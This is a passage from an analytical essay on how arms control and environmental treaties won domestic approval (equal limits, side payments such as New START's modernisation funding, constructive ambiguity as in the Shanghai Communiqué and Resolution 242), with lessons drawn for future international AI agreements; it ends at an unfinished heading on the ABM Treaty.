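Ford met Brezhnev near Vladivostok in November 1974 to settle the outline of the next treaty. Negotiators were considering two designs. One gave the Soviets more launchers and the Americans more missiles with multiple warheads, so that the inequalities would offset each other. The other set the same numbers for both sides. The defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged Ford to hold out for equal numbers, although they doubted that Moscow would agree.

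Brezhnev agreed that each side could have 2,400 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and could put multiple warheads on 1,320 of its missiles. Ford could then claim the equality that Jackson had demanded. At his news conference on 2 December, printed in the State Department's *The Department of State Bulletin* (1974), he called equality "the only basis on which an agreement was possible". The joint statement, in the copy at the Ford Library, refers to "equality and equal security", and the words "equal security" let the Soviets bring up their other rivals.

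The equal totals hid several inequalities. They excluded American nuclear aircraft based in Europe, which could reach the Soviet Union, as well as the British and French arsenals. They also did not limit the weight that missiles could carry, where the Soviets were well ahead. Brezhnev had to be careful about concessions. He told Ford that some Politburo members disliked détente and would desert him if he gave away too much.

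The agreement also permitted a great deal of growth. The Soviets had not yet deployed a missile with multiple warheads, so an equal limit of 1,320 such missiles let them add 1,320. Firmage and Henry calculated that the Soviet land-based force could grow from 1,410 warheads to 6,700 or more by 1985. Aviation Week (1974) wrote that the deal let both countries do "pretty much what they already contemplated".

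A reporter asked Ford whether he would stay below the ceiling or try to reach it. He said he would stay below it, but that the country had "an obligation to stay up to that ceiling". Papers Past's *U.S. view of Vladivostok* reports that General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also favoured building up within the limits. A ceiling becomes a target once a president has presented it at home as proof of equality, because falling short of it then looks like falling behind.

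Ford's defence was that the Soviets had planned to go well past both limits and that the Americans would have had to follow. He may have been right, and by his account the Soviets also had to remove about 300 launchers, which is a real cut. But his defence depended on an estimate of secret Soviet plans, which the public could not check.

Equal totals did not end the quarrel in Washington. In the talks with Brezhnev, the American side asked for a limit of 200, instead of 300, on the heaviest Soviet missiles with multiple warheads. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the admission that the difference had no strategic importance but would be "of great help politically". Brezhnev objected on the grounds of equal security. When SALT II reached the Senate in 1979 with equal overall limits, its opponents objected to disparities within those totals. The Heritage Foundation's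 *SALT II* sets out their argument that even small disparities mattered because American forces were becoming inferior. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to set the treaty aside, and it never voted on it.

### Zero for both in the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, ended the argument about components by banning the whole category. Neither country could keep any land-based missile, nuclear or conventional, with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. To comply, the United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846, according to the reference page *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

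Reagan could present the INF Treaty as a win more easily than Gorbachev could. He had first proposed eliminating the missiles in 1981, when many people thought the offer was designed to fail, though his negotiators also offered an interim deal with low, equal limits for both sides. A week after the signing, his adviser Paul Nitze told the National Press Club that he had had a draft of the zero treaty prepared before the talks began, in a speech filed under the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*. Reagan could therefore tell sceptics that the Soviets had accepted the American proposal and would scrap more than two missiles for every American one. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

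In Moscow the same ratio was the main complaint. Soviet citizens wrote to the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, to ask why their side was giving up more and why Britain and France could keep their missiles. Gorbachev and his officials had several answers:

- **The result is equal.** Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told televised hearings that "the final result is what counts", in the Los Angeles Times' *Critics Scarce as Soviets Open INF 'Hearings'*.
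- **The treaty removes a threat.** Gorbachev said in an interview with The Moscow Times (2012) that deploying the Soviet missiles had been a mistake, because it let the Americans place Pershing II missiles within five minutes' flight of Moscow. He compared that to a gun held to the head. None of the Soviet missiles in question could reach the United States.
- **A fairer count is nearly even.** Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the general staff, said that many Soviet missiles were old, and that among modern ones the Soviets would destroy 650 and the Americans 689.
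- **It saves money.** Military officials promised to free tens of thousands of soldiers and save more than $80 million, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pact to Free Troops, Save $80 Million, Soviet Military Says* reported.

Akhromeyev's count was selective. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet citizens, too, question the INF Treaty* pointed out that most of the modern Soviet missiles carried three warheads, so the gap in warheads was far larger than the gap in missiles. He also left out the shorter-range missiles, of which the Americans had almost none. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* lists one of these, the Oka (SS-23), among the Soviet military's most advanced systems. Soviet officers maintained that its range was only about 400 kilometres and that the ban should never have covered it. The stronger defence of the treaty was that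 it removed the Pershings, because that was true however the weapons were counted and the military cared about it.

Gorbachev's audience also had little power to refuse him. At the hearings, an American reporter asked where the Soviet counterpart was to Jesse Helms, the senator who led the opposition in Washington. An official answered that they would have to create one. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet approved the treaty unanimously the day after the Senate's vote.

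In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union finished destroying the missiles banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* recounts that the United States accused Russia in July 2014 of breaking the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, and that the State Department repeated the charge each year through 2018. Russia denied it. The Trump administration announced in October 2018 that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

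The dispute was about cheating, but each government also objected to the limit itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* notes that the ban did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, which Russian leaders said favoured the United States. The Americans objected that China, which had never joined, had built a large force of the missiles the United States had given up. By 2019, the ban that had set an equal limit of zero for the two countries in 1987 no longer looked equal to either of them.

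### Choosing a form that will last

The naval ratio and SALT I suggest that a visible inequality is usually hard to defend at home even when the wider balance is fair, because an opponent can state the complaint in one sentence while the reply takes a detailed explanation. Such a deal can still win approval and last for years. The House of Representatives approved the Interim Agreement by 330 votes to 7, according to Voteview, and Japan kept to its ratio for well over a decade. The damage came later, through Jackson's condition on the next treaty and through the politics of the Japanese navy. Unequal numbers therefore seem safest in a short agreement that a new one will replace, provided that the leader with the lower number can name the compensation in public. Japan's leaders could point to the freeze on Pacific bases, but Nixon's officials had to rely on secret or technical comparisons.

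Equal limits can still look unfair to one side. Before choosing a form of limit, a drafter should work out what each party could hold under it, what it would have to destroy or forgo, and how much it could still add. Opponents in each country will point to whichever of these figures looks worst for their side. The drafter should also count whatever falls outside the limit, such as a neighbour's forces or a similar weapon on a different platform. How much each party could still add deserves the most attention where technology is moving quickly, as with limits on AI computing.

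When the parties start far apart, different paths to the same end point can work better than different end points. The INF Treaty required both sides to eliminate the missiles it covered, which meant the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many as the United States. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries longer schedules. The INF example needs some caution, because the Soviet leader had a firm grip on his legislature and the treaty removed something his military feared. An elected leader who agreed to destroy a thousand more missiles than the other side would face real opponents, and would probably need to win more than an equal limit of zero.

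## Buying consent with side deals and compensation

A leader who can't win approval for an agreement on its terms alone can offer a side payment, a benefit separate from the main obligations that a government or domestic group receives in return for its consent. Governments have made side payments to rivals, to their own generals and senators, and to companies.

How much a leader has to concede to win approval at home depends partly on reputation. Goldfien argues that voters trust a peace offer more when it comes from a hawk, which could discourage elected doves from making one. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue that a dove can still get an arms treaty approved but has to give more away to do it. They call these extra concessions the ratification premium. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who lost to Nixon in 1968, could have gone to China as Nixon did, they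 write, "but his ticket would have been more expensive".

### Why doves pay more

Their model has three American politicians. The president negotiates a treaty with a rival country in which both sides cut their arms. A pivotal legislator casts the vote that decides ratification. An endorser is another legislator, who specialises in defence and whose opinion colleagues pay attention to. The rival will either keep the treaty, which makes the cuts safe, or cheat, which makes them dangerous. The president and the endorser know which, but the pivotal legislator has to guess.

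A hawk's signature on a treaty reassures legislators, as it reassures Goldfien's voters, but a strong dove's signature does not. A strong dove wants to cut arms whatever the rival does, and so might sign a dangerous treaty as readily as a safe one. If the legislature approved every treaty that doves signed, it would also encourage them to bring it bad ones, so it has to reject some of their treaties, including a few good ones.

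A dove can avoid this risk by proposing cuts so modest that a hawkish endorser supports them for nothing. For deeper cuts, the endorser wants something in return. Kreps and colleagues work out the least that the endorser will accept in a mathematical appendix. In words, it comes to this:

*smallest payment = value of no treaty − value of the treaty + partisan gain from blocking it*

All three values are the endorser's own. The partisan gain is what a member of the other party gets from denying the president a victory.

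In an invented example, a senator values having no treaty at 50 points and would gain 5 more from the president's defeat. She values the treaty at 45 if the rival will keep it and at 20 if the rival will cheat, so she needs 10 points of compensation to support a safe treaty and 35 to support a dangerous one. Colleagues who see her accept 10 can conclude that the treaty is safe, because she would have refused that amount for a dangerous one. Her endorsement is credible even though everybody knows that the president bought it.

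This works only if colleagues can see how much the endorser got, since a secret payment of 35 would look no different from one of 10. The endorser must also be someone who would mind a dangerous treaty. Buying the pivotal legislator's vote directly would cost the president more. The legislator doesn't know whether the treaty is safe, so the offer has to be so large that a president with a dangerous treaty would not want to match it.

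Endorsers demand more compensation when the cuts are deeper, when they are more hawkish and when the partisan gain is larger. Polarisation therefore increases the compensation that presidents, especially Democrats, must offer for a treaty. Some will decide that the endorser wants too much and risk a vote without the endorsement, or look for an agreement that doesn't need a vote.

Kreps and colleagues think the compensation usually takes the form of extra military effort in an area the treaty does not cover. An endorser who took an unrelated favour could hardly claim to be judging the country's safety. The extra spending partly offsets the treaty's cuts. In their model, a strong dove with an ambitious treaty can end up with a larger total military effort than a milder dove with a modest one. Voters are unlikely to notice the offset. Shortly before the Senate voted on New START in 2010, 83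 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

### SALT I and SALT II

Kreps and colleagues test the argument by comparing two pairs of treaties, each pair involving one Republican and one Democratic president. In 1972 Nixon had to defend SALT I, which set unequal missile numbers, to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and hawkish senators. When the Joint Chiefs asked at the last minute for more modern forces, the administration agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Nixon gave up little by agreeing, because he had asked for extra Trident money before the talks ended. His adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do anyway" what it had promised. Senator Jackson accepted a promise of equal numbers next time. The Senate approved both SALT I agreements by 88 votes to 2.

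Carter had a much harder time with SALT II. He had talked about eliminating all nuclear weapons in his inaugural address, then cancelled the B-1 and agreed to return the Panama Canal, and his opponents saw a pattern in these decisions. Two days after the 1978 midterm elections, Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, estimated that he had to keep every vote he had and win over 20 of 24 undecided senators.

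Carter looked for someone to endorse the treaty. To please Jackson, the administration had let one of his protégés join the negotiating team, but the protégé resigned just before the signing in June 1979, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, had presidential ambitions and came out against the treaty that month. Carter's staff had already identified Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on military matters, as someone who could answer Jackson.

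Nunn's main concern was the defence budget. Carter had requested growth of 3 percent a year after inflation, and in August Nunn and two colleagues asked for at least 4 to 5 percent. Carter resisted in public, conceded part of the increase in October, and announced about 4 percent on 12 December. He also faced pressure from the other side, as three senators had warned him in March against building up the arms that SALT did not cover.

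By then events were raising senators' demands faster than Carter could meet them. A row over a Soviet brigade in Cuba delayed the Senate's hearings from August, and the hostage crisis in Iran began in November. Five days after Carter's announcement, Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to him about America's "ongoing slippage" against the Soviet Union. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan at the end of December, Carter gave up on ratification. In terms of the model, senators had decided that the treaty was probably dangerous, and no compensation Carter could offer would have changed their minds. The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, thinks the Senate would have approved the treaty in mid or late August.

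That is only one scholar's judgement, and the comparison with Nixon is imperfect. Americans trusted Moscow much less in 1979 than in 1972, so a Republican might have struggled too. Nunn also doesn't fit the model well. The left–right scores that Kreps and colleagues use put him slightly to the left of the pivotal senator, and in their model an endorser in that position supports a safe treaty without getting anything in return. The scores may be a poor measure of his views on defence.

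### SORT and New START

The second pair is a better test because the treaties were more alike. George W. Bush signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) in 2002, after about five months of talks. Each side had to cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 within a decade. The treaty had no verification rules of its own and relied on an older treaty's inspections. Senator John Kerry, a Democrat, called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". The Senate voted 50 to 45 against strengthening verification, then approved the treaty 95 to 0 in March 2003. Bush had invaded Afghanistan and was about to invade Iraq, so few people worried that he was too soft.

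Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in April 2010. It limited deployed strategic warheads to 1,550 for each country. Like SORT, it did not require either country to destroy any warheads, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approval of New START Moves Nuclear Arms Control Forward* points out. By some counts SORT cut deeper, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried. New START had new inspections, which SORT's critics had wanted, and Obama's officials expected the Senate to approve it easily.

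They had underestimated how much Obama's reputation would matter. Senator Jeff Sessions argued that someone who believed in zero nuclear weapons could not negotiate effectively. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia at the National Security Council, told Kreps that Bush could have relied on "trust us" but that legislators did not think Obama had got the best deal.

New START needed 67 Senate votes, so Obama had to win over at least nine Republicans, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START*. The Republicans looked to Jon Kyl, their second-ranking senator, who had led the defeat of a nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. Administration officials were in touch with him at least thirty times. Kyl wanted more money for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. In May 2010 the administration sent Congress a ten-year plan worth $80 billion, which the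 Arms Control Association describes as an increase of $10 billion.

Then the Republicans gained six Senate seats in the November elections, and one Senate staffer remarked that "the price for New START just went up". The administration raised its plan to more than $85 billion (White House, *An Enduring Commitment to the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent*, 2010). It had already offered most of that sum in May, and would have spent much of it anyway. The two increases total about $15 billion, which is a fairer measure of what Obama paid. He also planned to spend about $100 billion on new missiles, submarines and bombers (Reif, *New START and Nuclear Modernization Funding*, 2013), but it is hard to tell how much he would have spent on them without the treaty.

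Kyl withdrew his support anyway. Obama went ahead without him, kept offering the modernisation money and enlisted senior Republicans from earlier administrations. Some senators feared that the treaty would restrict missile defence, so he promised in his *Letter to Senate Leadership on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2010) to keep building missile defences. On 20 December, in an exchange printed in the Congressional Record (2010), he wrote to Senator Lamar Alexander about the modernisation money and thanked him for supporting ratification. Alexander announced his support the next day, and Bob Corker and four other Republicans quickly followed. On 22 December the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour and Kyl against.

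So the payment designed to win one endorser also won over others, who could point to concessions that a well-known sceptic had extracted. Jobs at home may also have influenced Alexander and Corker, since both represented Tennessee and the November increase included more money for a uranium plant there. When a senator endorses a treaty partly for local jobs, the endorsement gives colleagues weaker evidence that the treaty is safe.

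| Treaty | President | Main payments at home | Senate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | Weapons he already wanted, and a promise of equal numbers next time | 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | Defence growth of about 4 percent instead of 3 | No vote |
| SORT, 2002 | Bush (Republican) | Almost nothing | 95–0 |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | About $15 billion more for the warhead complex, and assurances on missile defence | 71–26 |

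Four cases are too few to show how large the premium usually is, and presidents from the two parties differ in more than reputation. For instance, Obama's opponents had just won an election. But SORT and New START were too similar in substance for their terms to explain a difference of 26 opposing votes and many billions of dollars.

### What became of the New START bargain

In the model, the treaty and the payment take effect together or not at all, but real payments come later and depend on people who never promised anything. The shortfall began within days of the treaty's entry into force in February 2011, when the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee introduced a bill that cut $312 million from the administration's request for warhead work. House Republicans tried to cut almost $600 million the following year. Congress restored some of the money both times, but by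 2013 funding had fallen below the 2010 projections. Republicans on another House committee then accused Obama of breaking his word and tried to block money for carrying out the treaty. Reif, writing for an organisation that supports arms control, blames the Republicans, but their complaint had some basis because the administration had itself delayed an expensive plutonium facility in New Mexico.

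The promise on missile defence also went unfulfilled. In a letter to the Senate, available from the American Presidency Project, Obama said he planned to deploy all four phases of a system in Europe and would take "every action available to me" to support it, but warned that technology or the threat could change the later phases. In March 2013 his defence secretary cancelled the interceptor that the fourth phase depended on, as Durkalec recounts in *Modifications of the U.S. Missile Defence Plans in Europe*. Congressional Republicans mostly welcomed the wider set of changes that came with the cancellation, although Corker said losing the fourth phase concerned him, according to the Arms Control Association.

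The Russians had objected much sooner, because they could read what Obama's side was telling senators. In January 2011, in remarks quoted in the Congressional Record (2011), Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov rejected the Senate's view that the treaty's words linking offensive and defensive weapons were not binding. Assurances that help a government win votes at home may cause trouble with the other signatory.

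New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Putin had offered to keep to its main limits informally for another year, but the United States never formally replied. Trump said he wanted a better treaty. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Today, 2026).

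The weapons spending has continued after the limits ended. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) puts the cost of American plans at $946 billion over ten years. Only some of this goes back to Obama's bargain, because the figure covers all nuclear forces and later presidents and Congresses made their own decisions. Still, a programme that employs thousands of people is much harder to end than a treaty with an expiry date. A drafter who offers weapons programmes in exchange for consent should assume they will continue after the limits lapse.

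### The test ban and its safeguards

Kreps and colleagues leave out most of what presidents pay the military, because even Republicans need the support of the Joint Chiefs. John F. Kennedy made an unusually clear payment of this kind in 1963. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The Joint Chiefs said they could support it only with four safeguards:

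- a vigorous programme of underground tests
- well-funded weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty
- better means of detecting violations

Kennedy promised all four to the Senate's leaders in writing. Jackson endorsed the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

The safeguards had the drawback that the model predicts. The United States carried out more nuclear tests, all underground, in the three decades after the treaty than in the two decades before it. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the development of new weapons, a goal of many of its supporters.

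The last two safeguards were still better compensation than Carter's defence growth. They made Soviet cheating easier to detect and less harmful if it happened, so they addressed the main objection to the treaty as well as compensating the people who raised it. A larger defence budget might please sceptics but would not resolve their doubts about the treaty.

### The Jupiter missiles

A year earlier, Kennedy had also made a secret concession to a rival. In October 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey in return for the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba. Kennedy had little use for the 15 obsolete Jupiters. But he did not want Turkey and the other NATO allies to think he would trade away their defences under threat, and congressional elections were days away.

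On 27 October Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be gone within four or five months, provided that Moscow never described this as part of a deal. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw his missiles. The Americans removed the Jupiters by April 1963. Officials denied the trade in public and to Congress, and former members of the administration did not fully confirm it until the late 1980s.

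Kennedy's secret promise worked as a way out of the crisis. It needed no vote, it gave up little of military value, and the Soviet Union could see for itself whether the missiles had gone. But Khrushchev could not claim this gain at home, so he looked as if he had simply backed down. The colleagues who removed him from power two years later held Cuba against him.

The official story led Americans to believe that firmness alone had forced a Soviet retreat, which made later compromises look weaker than they were. A hidden concession suits an AI agreement poorly because the agreement would have to last for years, and if the secret came out during that time, opponents would attack the rest of the text as well.

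### Paying for the ozone layer

The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Its drafters openly compensated developing countries that used little of the chemicals by letting them delay their cuts for ten years. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to trade in CFCs with members, which gave them a reason to join.

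China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first, arguing that rich countries had damaged the ozone layer and should pay to fix it. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries cover the extra cost to developing countries of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. They set aside $160 million for the first three years and offered up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, so governments that receive the money can tell people at home that they help decide how to spend it.

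American industry stood to gain in the market from international limits on CFCs. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, backed such limits in 1986. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and the industry expected more regulation at home. An international limit would bind its European competitors too, and create customers for the substitutes that DuPont was developing. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol in 1988 by 83 votes to 0.

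Downs and colleagues' criticism that the protocol was shallow is partly right about the original text, which only required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. But that modest first deal helped make a full phase-out possible, because governments found it much easier to agree on one once the substitutes existed.

Rewarding industry caused a problem that took longer to appear. Some of the substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but can trap more than a thousand times as much heat as carbon dioxide. Governments had helped create a large market for HFCs, and in 2016 they had to negotiate the Kigali Amendment to phase them down.

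### The Senate and the Kigali Amendment

The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, an unusual result for a climate treaty, as OPB's *The U.S. ratifies treaty to phase down HFCs* (2022) reported. Weeks earlier, the Senate had split 50–50 on a large climate spending law, and the vice president had to break the tie. Georgetown Law's *The Kigali Amendment* suggests that the amendment won more support because of its effect on business, since it did not touch fossil fuels.

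Companies pushed for the treaty. The US Chamber of Commerce urged senators to vote yes and said it might count the vote in its annual scorecard, according to Inside Climate News' *Senate Votes to Ratify the Kigali Amendment*. Industry estimated that the treaty would bring 33,000 manufacturing jobs and $12.5 billion in new investment, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *US Senate votes to ratify the Kigali Amendment*. These estimates came from companies that stood to gain, but senators could still cite them. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, called the vote a "win-win-win" for jobs, investment and climate leadership in the Congressional Record's *Treaty Document No. 117-1* (2022).

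Republicans who voted yes had a different argument. In *Kennedy statement on Kigali Amendment passage*, John Kennedy of Louisiana explained that members would restrict trade with countries outside the agreement, giving China an advantage if the United States stayed out. The trade limits from 1987 were still winning votes 35 years later. Even so, more than half of Republican senators voted no, Rogers and Barrett reported in *Senate approves treaty to combat climate crisis*.

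The treaty also required very little new from American companies. Under a 2020 law passed with support from both parties, the government had already ordered an 85 percent cut in HFCs over 15 years, according to WRI's *U.S. Senate Ratifies Kigali Amendment to Phase Down HFC Emissions* (2022). Ratification mostly brought benefits, such as access to export markets. The vote is therefore weak evidence that rewarding industry can win approval for a demanding treaty. It is better evidence for passing the domestic law first, with industry's help, and ratifying afterwards.

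Compensation for other countries caused some resentment even here. China counts as a developing country under the protocol and has a later schedule, and the Senate attached a declaration that China should no longer have that status. The concession made sense when China was poor, but it had become hard to defend in Washington.

### Whom to pay

Each kind of payment has its own cost and its own way of going wrong.

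| Who receives it | What it costs | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Another government (the Jupiter missiles, the Multilateral Fund, later schedules) | Money, time or a military asset, and criticism at home for rewarding a rival | If it is secret, the recipient can't claim it. If it is public and lasts, voters may come to resent it. |
| Domestic sceptics (SALT II, New START, the test ban safeguards) | Spending outside the treaty that offsets part of the cut | The sceptic may take the concession and still vote no, or a later legislature may not deliver it. The spending may also outlast the treaty. |
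| Industry (CFC substitutes, Kigali) | Little public money, but companies gain influence over the terms | The agreement may ask for little, and companies may profit from a new harm. |

Companies need the least compensation when they can sell what the agreement makes necessary, as DuPont could sell substitutes for the CFCs restricted by the Montreal Protocol. Makers of chip-monitoring equipment and firms that test AI models would be in the same position. A company whose largest model exceeded the limit would not have this advantage, and nobody could sell it a substitute for the model.

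The Multilateral Fund is probably the best model for countries with little computing power, since it pays for a specific cost and gives them a say in the spending. Payments between rivals are safer when they don't add to the danger the agreement is meant to reduce. One difficulty with trading chip access for AI limits is that it could add to that danger.

Sceptics in the legislature are likely to ask for more military AI, and a drafter should work out the net effect before agreeing. Suppose a limit cuts the computing power used for the most dangerous kinds of training by 100 units (an invented figure), and the endorser wants a new defence programme, outside the limit, that uses 60. The net reduction is then 40 units, and less if the rival responds with a programme of its own. Kreps and colleagues noticed that Moscow did not seem to object to Carter's and Obama's extra spending, but both sides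 knew roughly what a new submarine could do. They could not be as sure about a secret AI programme. Both sides would more easily accept money for monitoring, for protecting model weights from theft or for recovering from a breach, much as they did the better safeguards in 1963.

Kreps and colleagues warn that their argument may not apply to subjects where companies have a lot at stake, because more groups then want payment and the president has less of an advantage in information. AI is one of those subjects. The people who know most about whether a limit is safe often work for the companies it would restrict, and they may gain or lose billions of dollars depending on the answer. A government that wants a credible endorser for an AI agreement may first have to give some sceptical legislators and their expert advisers the access and staff to judge it for themselves.

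## Deciding what to leave ambiguous

Some disagreements survive every adjustment to the limits and every side payment. Negotiators then often write a sentence that each government can read in its own way. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity: deliberately open wording that lets parties sign while reading the text differently. It usually takes one of four forms:

- an undefined term, where the parties agree on a word such as "guardrails" and never settle what it covers
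- silence, where the text leaves out a question on which the parties disagree
- separate national statements, where each government sets out its own position in the same document or in its own readout, meaning its public account of a meeting
- a definition put off until later, where the parties promise to settle the meaning at a future meeting

The invented countries A and B show why ambiguity is tempting. A's legislators wanted at least 8 inspection visits a year, and B's security service allowed at most 6. If the treaty calls for "regular visits", both countries can approve it. But neither has changed its position, so when A asks for a seventh visit and B refuses, A will think B is cheating while B will think it has kept its word.

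Now suppose the two countries have really agreed on 7 visits, but A's leader calls them inspections and B's leader calls them technical exchanges. That disagreement could last for decades, because both governments do the same thing whichever name they use.

### The case for and against

In *Use of Ambiguities in Peace Agreements* (2001), Dražen Pehar, a scholar of diplomatic language, defends ambiguity for cases where the parties have strong, opposed interests, neither will give up its main demand, and time is running out. An ambiguous formula lets each side keep its own view of how things should go while giving both a common language to use later. On this argument, critics are wrong to compare an ambiguous agreement with a clear one, because the real alternative was no agreement.

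The usual objection is that ambiguity only postpones the dispute until governments have to act. By then each side has told its public that its own reading is the right one, so giving way is harder than it would have been before signing. The stronger party may also simply act on its own reading. In Putnam's terms, the two countries' win-sets still don't overlap, and each has ratified its own reading of the same text.

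In *Agreeing to Disagree* (2004), the international lawyer Michael Byers saw an unexpected benefit in the ambiguity of UN Security Council Resolution 1441, which the Council adopted unanimously in November 2002. The resolution found Iraq in "material breach" of its duty to disarm and provided for the Council to meet again if Iraq failed to comply, but it left unclear whether using force required a second vote. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq four months later without one and claimed the Council's authority. France and Russia, among others, rejected the claim.

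Byers thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and protected the law. Because the two sides argued over what the Council had authorised, neither had to deny that states need authorisation. That is a real benefit, but the ambiguity did not stop the war. The negotiators had left open who decides what follows from a breach.

### The Shanghai Communiqué

President Nixon and the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, issued the Shanghai Communiqué in February 1972, at the end of Nixon's visit to China. Their governments had no diplomatic relations and disagreed about Vietnam, Korea and above all Taiwan, whose government the United States still recognised as China's. Kissinger recounts in his memoir *White House Years* (1979) that he had brought a conventional draft stressing agreement, but Zhou rejected it and proposed that each side state its differences openly.

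The Chinese side stated that Taiwan was a province of China. The American side said it "acknowledges" that all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it, and said it did not challenge that position. Because the United States had described a Chinese belief without agreeing with it, Nixon could tell conservatives at home that he had not conceded Taiwan, and Zhou could still tell the Communist Party that the Americans no longer disputed the claim.

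The negotiators also left America's defence treaty with Taiwan out of the communiqué. Kissinger reaffirmed the treaty orally at a press briefing in Shanghai, and the Chinese did not object.

When the two countries established relations in 1979, the United States again "acknowledged the Chinese position". The Chinese text replaced the 1972 verb with a stronger one, *chengren*, which usually means "recognise". American officials told the Senate that they regarded the English text as binding. The difference in translation has caused arguments ever since but has not obliged either government to do anything new.

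Ambiguous wording about conduct can lead to repeated disputes, as it did with a third communiqué in 1982. The United States said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan, "leading, over a period of time, to a final resolution". The text gave no end date or rate of reduction. President Reagan wrote a private memorandum making any reduction conditional on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. China called this a violation, and the two governments still argue over almost every large sale.

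Even so, the 1972 formula helped two nuclear powers to trade and talk for half a century. It succeeded only in the sense that the parties managed the dispute, because it left Taiwan's status unsettled and the danger of war over it unresolved. Officials still pay attention to the choice of verb. In the Chinese foreign ministry's readout of the September 2026 talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi hopes that the United States will adhere to a position of "opposing" Taiwan independence. Two months later, according to Xinhua's report from Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States "does not support" it.

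### Resolution 242 and the missing article

In the war of June 1967, Israel captured the Sinai peninsula and the Gaza Strip from Egypt, the West Bank and East Jerusalem from Jordan, and the Golan Heights from Syria. On 22 November the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, which Britain's ambassador, Lord Caradon, had drafted. It called for the "withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict" and for respect for every state's right to live in peace within secure and recognised boundaries.

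The English text of UN Security Council Resolution 242 has no "the" before "territories" in its clause on Israeli withdrawal. Soviet diplomats had asked for "all", and the British and Americans refused. Israel could therefore read the clause as requiring it to leave only some of the land, while Arab governments pointed to the preamble, which rejects the acquisition of territory by war, and to the French version, which reads naturally as "the territories". The resolution also set no order or timing. Israel wanted peace treaties before any withdrawal, Egypt wanted withdrawal first, and each could cite the resolution.

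Egypt, Jordan and Israel all accepted UN Security Council Resolution 242, and would not have done so if the text had settled either point. The resolution later gave Egypt and Israel an agreed starting point for the Camp David accords. Israel withdrew from almost all of Sinai by April 1982 under their 1979 peace treaty, and returned the small Taba strip in 1989 after international arbitration. So the ambiguity helped once the two governments were ready to negotiate the details.

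The ambiguity in UN Security Council Resolution 242 did less where the parties were not ready to settle. In 1978 Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin denied that the resolution required a withdrawal from the West Bank, and Israel still controls that territory and the Golan Heights. Different wording might not have changed this, since the Council had no plan to force Israel out. But for nearly sixty years, the missing "the" before "territories" has let each side claim that it is the one obeying the resolution.

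### The ABM Treaty and its "broad" reading

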